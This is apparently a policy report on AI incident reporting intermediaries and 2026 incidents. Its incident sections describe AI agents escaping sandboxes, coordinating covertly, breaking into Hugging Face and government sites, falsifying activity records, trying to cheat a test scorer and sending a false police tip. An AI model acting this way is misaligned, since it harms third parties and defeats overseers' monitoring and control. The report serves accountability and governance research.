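# Trusted intermediaries and the reporting of AI safety incidents by developers

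## What a reporting intermediary does and why incidents go unreported

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or foreseeably could have. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses the term in this broad sense, which includes near misses. The developer usually learns of an incident first, because it holds the logs and employs the people who read them. Regulators, rival developers and the public then depend on the company, or on someone who works there, to tell them. In 2026 several serious AI incidents came to light late or through parties other than the developer.

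A reporting intermediary is a body that receives incident reports from those involved and stands between them and the regulator or the public. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) made an early case for one in AI, based on a collective action problem. A developer that discloses its failures bears the reputational damage alone. It cannot trust competitors to disclose theirs, so it stays quiet, even if every developer would gain from a shared record. They suggested that developers could disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party until the law requires sharing. Whether this would increase reporting depends a good deal on why incidents go unreported.

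### Forms of intermediary

A neutral public agency collects reports but has no power to punish anyone for what is in them. The standard example is NASA, which takes confidential reports on aviation safety on behalf of the US aviation regulator. The recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it but does not tell others, so an agency can call the reporter to ask what happened next. It could not do this with an anonymous report, which hides the author from the recipient as well.

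The firms in an industry may instead fund and govern their own sector association. It will probably understand the technology better than a government office does, but it answers to the firms whose failures it hears about. Avin and colleagues also note that cooperation between AI developers can raise antitrust concerns.

An information exchange passes warnings among its members, so that when a fault is found at one firm, others exposed to it learn of it. Cybersecurity has many such exchanges, and in July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended one to share AI-security threat information across critical infrastructure. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) call this a positive first step but say it falls short of a system for reporting harmful events in general.

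Auditors don't quite fit the definition, because they look for information instead of waiting for a report, but they are still intermediaries. Avin and colleagues describe an auditor as getting access to restricted information and then either vouching for the developer's claims or releasing its findings in anonymised or aggregated form.

### Employees and firms

A developer includes at least two potential reporters: an employee who saw something and the firm, which must decide whether to tell outsiders. Research on workplace injuries has long treated the two separately. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed twenty US studies and treated the worker's report to management or to the compensation programme as the first step, where many workers run into difficulty. If the worker never makes that report, the firm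 may have nothing to pass on.

An engineer who reports a failure risks their career and gains little personally, and legal protection is patchy. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, observe that many whistleblower laws centre on violations of law, whereas a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have broken no law. The company, for its part, worries about its reputation, lawsuits, regulatory attention and trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, cites trade secrets as a cause of under-reporting and offers European aviation law as a counterexample. That law combines a duty to report with de-identification (removing details that could reveal who filed the report) and non-punitive treatment of the reporter. This shows that a duty to report can coexist with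 leniency, but it is weaker evidence about trade secrets, because a promise not to punish a pilot does not address an airline's fear of its competitors.

The two reporters' interests can also conflict. An employee's report to an outside body may expose the employer, so management can become more nervous about a channel that better protects staff.

### Four steps from event to report

Some incidents never reach a register because nobody detects them, and others because nobody recognises them as incidents. Of those that are recognised, some fall outside the reporting duty, and some are covered but nobody files a report.

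A lab's automated monitoring probably misses some safety incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the cases. Production incidents in a cloud service differ from safety incidents, so the figure is only a rough guide.

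Incidents can also go unreported because no one recognizes them. A strange log entry becomes an incident only when someone decides it is one, and definitions differ on what counts. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by volunteers and researchers, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the definition proposed in 2024 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, excludes them. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for detecting near misses in AI, though mature high-risk industries build such detection into their monitoring.

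Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to tell an authority about events that meet a stated threshold, and the thresholds for AI are high. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) only if it results in death or bodily injury.

A duty to report incidents does not guarantee that people will file reports. Bommasani and colleagues mention evidence of low compliance even with mandatory schemes, giving the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines as an example.

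Some invented numbers show how the losses compound. Of 100 incidents, staff detect and recognise 50, the duty to report covers 20 of those, and firms file reports on 10. The reporting rate, meaning the share of all incidents that are reported, is 10%. If firms trusted an intermediary enough to file every required report, the register would receive 20. If the legislature instead extended the duty to all 50 recognised incidents and firms still filed half of the required reports, the register would receive 25.

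So a broad duty with a mediocre filing rate can produce more reports than a narrow duty with perfect filing. This assumes that firms would file the 30 newly covered incidents as readily as the old 20, which they might not, because the new ones would tend to be milder and easier to hide. The broad duty still produces more reports as long as firms file more than a third of the new incidents, since 10 plus a third of 30 is 20. Neither reform would produce reports of the 50 incidents that nobody noticed.

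An intermediary can also learn of incidents that reporting laws don't cover, by accepting voluntary reports. Gailmard and colleagues recommend roughly this arrangement, with mandatory reporting for a narrow set of severe events, at least at first, and voluntary reporting for lesser harms. In the example, if firms volunteered one in five of the 30 uncovered incidents, the register would gain six reports.

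### When a firm files

Take a firm that knows it has a reportable incident. Let R be the cost of reporting it: the fine if there is one, legal exposure, bad press, secrets given away, staff time. Let q be the chance that the incident comes out anyway, and D the cost to the firm of being found to have stayed silent. A firm that weighs only these things reports if

R < qD.

With R = 10 and D = 40, a firm that puts the chance of discovery, q, at 0.1 stays silent, because reporting costs 10 and silence has an expected cost of 4. At q = 0.5, the expected cost of silence is 20, so the firm reports. The two costs are equal at q = 0.25. If something cuts R to 3, the firm reports even at q = 0.1, because 3 is less than 4.

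The forms of intermediary act on different terms. The table shows what each could do by design, not how well real bodies have done it.

| Form | R, cost of reporting | q, chance of discovery | D, cost of exposed silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral public agency | Lowers it by keeping names from the regulator | Raises it only if employees can report and the agency can act on what they say | Little effect |
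| Sector association | Lowers it if rivals report too; raises it if they can exploit the report | Raises it if members inspect one another | Raises it through peer pressure or expulsion |
| Information exchange | Lowers it where the law shields shared material; warnings from others offset the rest | Slight effect, when one warning prompts others to look | Raises it if silent members lose access |
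| Auditor | Little effect | Raises it by reading records and questioning staff | Raises it if failing an audit has consequences |

An agency that promises secrecy acts almost entirely on R, and an auditor almost entirely on q. They could complement each other, but it would be hard for one organisation to do both, because a firm will tell less to a confidential listener that may later inspect it. The auditor's entry under D is also conditional. Avin and colleagues stress that audits add to trust only if failing one has real consequences and the auditors have strong incentives to report accurately. An auditor whom the firm pays and can replace may lack those incentives.

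Near misses are the hard case for the inequality. If nothing bad happened and no duty to report applied, a firm found to have kept quiet suffers little, so D is close to zero and raising q achieves almost nothing. Getting near misses reported then requires making R very small or giving the firm something in return. Bommasani and colleagues make the related point that reporting works better for risks that reporters themselves want addressed.

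### What the economics of self-reporting adds

The inequality is a loose version of a result in law and economics. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled an authority that examines people with probability p, at a cost of c per examination, and imposes a sanction s on those it finds to have done harm. Someone who reports their own harm pays r and is not examined. People report if r is no greater than ps.

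In the model, the best value for r is ps, the expected penalty for silence. A person considering the act then faces the same expected penalty as before, so deterrence does not change. But the authority no longer has to examine those who confess, which saves pc on each of them. If people dislike risk, there is a second gain, because a certain small penalty replaces a gamble on a large one. With the numbers above, a maximum penalty of 40 and a one-in-ten chance of discovery give a self-reporting penalty of 4, a discount of 36. At even odds of discovery, the right discount is only 20. Leniency should therefore shrink as evidence accumulates, and a firm that comes forward when outsiders already know part of what happened should get a smaller discount.

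This matters for safe harbours, which are promises in law or policy that a qualifying report will bring no penalty or a smaller one. A firm that has an incident faces an expected loss of R if it reports and qD if it does not, and it chooses the lower. When q is 0.1, cutting R from 10 to 3 lowers the firm's expected loss from 4 to 3. Deterrence weakens slightly, but the authority gets a report it would not otherwise have had. When q is 0.5, the same cut lowers the expected loss from 10 to 3, which weakens deterrence more, and the firm would have reported anyway.

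Kaplow and Shavell give reasons why people still stay silent. The discount for reporting may be too small. People may underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, or may not realise what they have done (a firm may not know that a chemical it uses is regulated). Some also know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. This last reason is a problem for AI incident reporting, because a lab can tell which of its failures left traces outside the company and which happened in an internal test that only a few people saw. If it reports only the failures that are likely to be detected, the register will fill with incidents that would have surfaced anyway.

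Processing reports also costs money. In the model, if each payment the authority collects costs d to process, self-reporting pays for itself only when pc exceeds (1 − p)d. At p = 0.1, an examination would have to cost more than nine times as much as processing a self-report. That condition seems likely to hold for frontier AI, because investigating a large model from outside is expensive, but it may well fail if many of the reports are trivial.

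The more serious limit is that the authority in the model chooses the penalty r, whereas much of R for an AI developer is outside the authority's control. Say R = 10 consists of a fine of 2 and commercial damage of 8. If the regulator waives the fine, the firm will still compare 8 with 4 and not report. An intermediary can help here in a way that a more lenient penalty schedule cannot, because confidentiality and de-identification can reduce the commercial damage. The model also assumes that the wrongdoer usually knows about the act. A firm that expects reporting to hurt it can look less hard for incidents, so that some go undetected and it never has to decide whether to report them.

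The same reasoning applies to staff. Kaplow and Shavell note that employers may punish workers who admit to pilfering less severely than those they catch. Each engineer has their own R, q and D, and anything that gets engineers to talk to an outside body raises q for the firm, provided the body can act on what they say.

### Reading a rise in reports

If reports double after an intermediary opens, the cause could be greater candour, more incidents or better detection. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue that raw counts combine the propensity to observe and report incidents, the scale on which people use the systems, and the frequency of harm per use. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and estimated 2 for 2024 and between 10,014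 and 110,025 for 2025. Three of the twelve entries for 2025 were composites, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A single aggregate disclosure can change a total by orders of magnitude even when chatbots' behaviour has not changed.

They propose estimating exposure and harm separately and comparing trends, arguing that trends are more reliable than levels when reporting bias is stable. This is sensible for most purposes, but it is little help in judging an intermediary, whose purpose is to change that bias.

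A second count that does not depend on the reporters helps reveal underreporting. In occupational injury statistics, two such counts can differ widely. *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness* (Marcum, Chin and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that the main US survey of employers misses 20% to 70% of cases compared with workers' compensation records, which also undercount them. In Brazil, according to *Spatial Discrepancies Between Health and Social Security Reports*, the health system recorded an average of 170,429 work-related injuries and diseases a year, even though its register has universal scope and notification is compulsory. The social security ministry recorded an average of 651,341 a year.

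Two incomplete lists of incidents can be used to estimate the total number. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) applied this method, called capture–recapture, to the national injury register and an insurer's records. If the register holds 200 cases, the insurer holds 150, and 60 appear on both lists, then the register includes 40% of the insurer's cases. If it also includes 40% of all cases, the total is 500. This estimate is valid only if appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other. Serious cases tend to appear on both, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated reporting rate too high.

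A second list helps distinguish the possible explanations for a doubling in reports. If incidents have become more frequent, both lists should grow. If firms have become more candid, the register should grow while the outside list stays roughly flat, and a larger share of the outside cases should also appear in the register. Better detection would produce much the same pattern as candour, so distinguishing the two requires internal evidence, such as when the firm first knew of each event and whether a new monitor found it. Deaths are hard to hide, so a jump in near misses alongside a steady number of grave cases also suggests more candour or better detection rather than more danger.

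For AI, the second list is the weaker one. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes that governments support third-party databases to cross-check what industry reports. But those databases draw mostly on the news, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that they over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. They normally don't record a model misbehaving during training inside a lab. To measure reporting rates for such failures, someone outside the reporting line would have to sample the labs' own logs, starting before the intermediary opens.

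## AI incidents of 2026: what the law required and what developers disclosed

California has required developers of the largest AI models to report certain incidents since 1 January 2026, and the EU has had a comparable duty since August 2025. A run of serious incidents came out in the summer and autumn of 2026, often late and often through outsiders. The cases suggest that this happened mostly because the laws left out the events that mattered, rather than because developers ignored the laws. In several cases the developer had not noticed the event, and a duty to report does little to reveal events that developers miss.

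### California's threshold

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to a legal summary on LexBlog, these reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a firm can comply without the public learning about the incident. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers that break the law, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

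Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass, where an analysis by the California State Assembly puts the bar at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage;
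- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone comes to harm. California Compute (2025) reproduces a committee analysis listing amendments to the bill that narrowed some categories to incidents with actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The definition of catastrophic risk in the bill text includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), but evasion alone does not trigger a report.

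Large developers do give the state some information about their internal use of models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page quotes a provision under which they send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. These assessments cover what might happen, so a developer can file every summary on time without mentioning an incident in its own test environment.

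### The EU and New York

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner for deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has little practical effect yet, because the EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

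The reporting deadlines for general-purpose models are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply with Article 55. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to send a first report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Code's inclusion of cybersecurity breaches mattered in July because the Act's own definition of a serious incident does not name them.

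The Act largely excludes models that a developer uses only for research before they reach the market. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, recommends that legislators extend both the US state laws and the EU rules to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

New York's RAISE Act applied to none of the incidents of 2026 because its enforcement was delayed to 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that set the later date and brought the act closer to California's law, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. That period starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, whereas California's starts only when the incident is definite, according to Route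 Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). A firm that is unsure what it has seen will therefore have less room to wait in New York, though the faster deadline won't affect events below the reporting threshold. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the act and publish an annual report on AI safety, according to the sponsor's announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

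### The Hugging Face breach in date order

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. The models, running as agents, escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. The agents cooperated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep many of them apart.

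Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. By 12 May, agents in training runs had started leaving one another messages. In late May an internal team noticed some of this, along with internet access that OpenAI had not allowed, but the finding was not widely shared. Heavy agent activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or why the agents' communication mattered. They repaired the damage, and the cybersecurity tests resumed.

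The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and widened their access over the next two days. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, by the public broadcaster KQED, reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. On 19 July, agents' activity in OpenAI's internal systems set off an alarm there, and the next day OpenAI's investigators connected this activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and told the public on 21 July.

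OpenAI disclosed the breach ten days after it began, but only one day after learning what it was dealing with. A 72-hour deadline running from 20 July would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August, so OpenAI would have met both.

A deadline could have helped only if it had started running earlier. A team at OpenAI first saw agents using the internet without permission about eight weeks before 21 July. If a developer "discovers" an incident when any employee sees it, and if that first sighting was reportable, the 15 days would have run out in mid-June. If discovery instead requires somebody in charge to understand what happened, firms whose staff escalate problems badly get more time to report, which seems like a bad incentive to write into law.

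OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. It already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI also failed to catch other signs in time. In a Reuters story published by The Straits Times as *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller described evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity he flagged. The researchers who spoke to Reuters thought the probing went beyond what OpenAI had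 described in August.

### Why California received no report and the EU did

At a hearing in the state Assembly on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. No one had died or been injured, and nothing suggested damage on the scale of $1 billion.

KQED gave a further reason, that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to the deception category and covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. Two weeks after the hearing, outside investigators reported that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. One could argue that this was deception aimed at monitoring, and the question would then be whether it showed materially increased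 catastrophic risk. Cal OES has publicly taken a narrow view of what must be reported. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, went further and said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. Compliance is hard for outsiders to check because the reports are confidential and the threshold is so high that developers may have had nothing to report.

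OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI. The Code's five-day rule for reporting cybersecurity breaches may explain why, since OpenAI had signed the Code and the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an internal research model. OpenAI may also have thought that failing to report would look bad once the story was public. Either way, it reported to the authority with the broader reporting trigger but not to the one with the narrow trigger. GovAI adds that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

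### The outside investigation

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. It also discloses that METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.

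The investigation was originally planned to last two days. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted gaps in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice to fill them. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the model most responsible for the attack, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use.

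METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, all on a small scale as far as METR could tell. Three people could not read all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement METR rates as significantly worse than human researchers'.

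These findings contain much more information about the agents than about the company. OpenAI set the study period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's network. The parties also agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. For understanding incident reporting, it would be most useful to learn who knew what in May and why the information went no further. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that this remains an open question, although he thought the researchers had done a good job with what they had.

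OpenAI could also redact non-public information, other than the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. In a footnote, METR says it was aware that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator who relies on developers' invitations has to consider whether it will be invited again, even if, like METR, it takes no fee. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since announced his own investigation, which does not require OpenAI's consent.

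### Other incidents and their delays

The German wiki case looks the most like deliberate silence. According to the timeline in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), agents were active on the wiki, a site for software developers, between 24 May and 22 June. They left roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, reconstructed the deleted pages and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

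The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it hidden while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared, whereas the Hugging Face incident had gone through the standard procedure for security incidents. A spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

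Even by OpenAI's own account, how staff labeled an event affected whether outsiders heard about it. Companies have established practices for notifying the victims of a security breach, but OpenAI said it had none for a model that misbehaves on someone else's website. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing misalignment incidents.

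In the Australian case, an OpenAI model in training gained access on 18 June to non-public files on a government portal for Medicare and pharmaceutical statistics. The portal holds no individual medical information. OpenAI notified the responsible agency, Services Australia, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. Without knowing when OpenAI noticed the access, we can't tell whether the delay came from slow detection, slow reporting or both.

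Outsiders found further cases in public records. Cable and colleagues searched the logs of a web security service and reported, through the AI oversight lab Transluce, that agents had tried to hack three public data providers. A follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), described a failed attempt on a site of the US Department of Education. According to TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites*, the attempt took place on 17 June and the department heard about it on 25 September, 100 days later. Some evidence suggests the agents were OpenAI's, but nobody had confirmed this when the story ran.

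According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, the Hugging Face breach involving OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. The review found Anthropic's first cases, three tests in which Claude models had reached the open internet from misconfigured environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, and Anadolu Agency reported at the time that the tests dated back to April. Anthropic learned of the OpenAI breach from the news, although an information exchange is supposed to spread such warnings.

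*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes more incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form found the real one online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Anthropic reported this to the government itself. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

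None of these events appears to have met SB 53's threshold, so California would not have required reports of them even if the developers had noticed them at once. The last column of the table gives the step that delayed notice for reasons other than the law's scope.

| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Affected party or public told | Event to notice | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
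| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July, by OpenAI | 10 days | Detection, after staff missed the meaning of signs in May |
| German wiki | 24 May–22 June | Weeks before September, per Reuters | 4 September, by outsiders | 74 days after the last activity | Filing |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | 10 September, by OpenAI | 84 days | Detection or filing |
| US Education Department | 17 June | Unknown; developer unconfirmed | 25 September | 100 days | Probably detection |
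| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | Late July | 30 July, by Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest | Detection |
| Visa applications | May and August | Unknown | By October, by Anthropic | Up to five months | Detection or filing |
| Philadelphia police tip | July | Late September | Early October, by Anthropic | Two to three months | Detection |

More of the delay came from detecting incidents than from filing reports. A confidential body that waits for reports could have done little about the police tip or Anthropic's test breaches, because for most of that time nobody was in a position to report them. It might have helped with the wiki if someone at OpenAI had been willing to report to it.

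This count probably makes the developers' record look better than it was. The table would omit an incident that a firm noticed and successfully concealed, but would include one that nobody noticed until an outsider or a later review found it. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, KQED similarly pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not show that nothing had happened there. According to The Indian Express, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have since reported incidents of their own, months after they happened.

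The number of incidents is a further difficulty for any broader reporting duty. OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents by October, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of an Axios report. Many of these came from adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a test environment in 1.5% of runs, in a test where it could not finish its task any other way. A law that required a separate report on every such attempt would make the serious cases hard to find, but an exemption for everything inside an evaluation would have covered the events leading up to the Hugging Face incident.

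### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, OpenAI published its promised framework and disclosed six earlier incidents for the first time (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The models' actions included concealing mistakes, using an exposed credential without permission and uploading files to public websites. The earliest incident happened in October 2025.

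According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered at least three of the incidents on 25 May, one on 9 July and one on 9 August. It disclosed them between 38 and 114 days after discovering them. OpenAI had no duty to tell anyone about the incidents, and its practice until then was to collect several cases and publish them together.

Under OpenAI's new process, any employee can flag a suspected incident, and senior safety and alignment staff assign it to one of three tracks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. OpenAI will publish an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations can take longer, particularly when they involve third parties. OpenAI says it will publish even before it has fully fixed the behaviour.

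The reported framework would be an improvement for simpler cases. If its deadlines run from discovery, OpenAI would have published the May incidents by 10 June even on the twelve-day track, more than three months before it did. But the events that outsiders most need to know about are likely to fall on the slowest track. The Hugging Face, wiki and Medicare portal incidents all involved third parties, and the framework sets no fixed limit for such cases. They can reasonably take longer, because a company should tell the victim before the public and may need the victim's logs to understand what happened. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave much the same explanation in October, when he admitted that disclosure had been slower than the company would have liked. But a deadline for notifying the victim need not depend on when the public account is ready.

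OpenAI also still judges its own incidents. In the earlier inequality, R < qD, the framework probably raises D, the damage to a firm if its silence is exposed, because a firm that hides an incident now breaks a rule it has announced. The framework may bring more incidents to senior staff, which would have helped in May. It does little to raise q, the chance of discovery, because nobody outside OpenAI can see what employees flagged or how their superiors sorted it. OpenAI calls the framework a first step and says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

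### Incidents at outside evaluators

Developers increasingly hire or invite others to test their models, and some of the incidents of 2026 happened during those tests. Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity evaluations, explained one of them in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Its engineers had invented a company name for a test scenario, and the name matched a real domain. In a separate test that Irregular ran on 29 July, OpenAI's models went beyond their intended boundaries. OpenAI described the episode publicly about a week later, according to CyberScoop, and said it would review how it handles third-party testing.

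The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was similarly quick to disclose an incident. Its *Incident Report* describes how agents in a routine evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This happened between 25 and 28 July, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the technical paper on 5 August. The institute counted 19 instances across 122 attempts at two test challenges. The attempts were unsuccessful, and it knew of no real-world harm.

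Both disclosures took days instead of months. Their timing is a simpler explanation for this than the evaluators' independence. Hugging Face had been in the news since mid-July, so people were watching for this kind of behaviour and expected to hear about it. The institute also has no product to sell, so it has less to lose by reporting.

*AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that agents probed its site and impersonated staff on three occasions in October, during an alignment evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs. The agents accessed no private data. Epoch AI could publish the account itself because it had records of the probing and knew which evaluation the agents came from. The operators of the German wiki had no comparable account from OpenAI.

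SB 53 and Article 55 place their duties on developers. An evaluator that runs someone else's model is generally not a developer, so if a test goes wrong on its premises, the evaluator may have no duty to report it and the developer may not know there is anything to report. An intermediary that accepts reports only from the large labs could miss the same incidents.

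## Aviation: reports sent to NASA instead of the regulator

Anyone who notices a hazard in American aviation, such as a pilot or mechanic, can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sets aviation rules and penalizes pilots who break them, pays for ASRS but normally doesn't learn who filed a report. People who want a similar body for AI often point to ASRS, which has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976. But the FAA also waives the penalty for many violations when the pilot has filed a report, so it is hard to tell how much of the reporting is due to the waiver and how much to NASA's position between pilots and the regulator.

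### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in northern Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the details to pilots elsewhere.

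According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the other airline, United, had also told the FAA that the wording of approach clearances confused some of its crews, and the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information. The crew had reported the problem to the airline and the airline had raised it with the regulator, so more reporting would not have helped unless somebody had the job of acting on the reports.

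### The regulator's first attempt

The FAA opened its own Aviation Safety Reporting Program in April 1975. On the report form, it promised not to take disciplinary action over an incident reported within five days. According to AOPA, the programme had received no reports after six months.

*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law review article, traces the pilots' distrust to an earlier FAA study of near midair collisions. Pilots had supplied the data, and many came to believe that the FAA had kept the results from them and manipulated or left out what they had sent. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself and suggested NASA.

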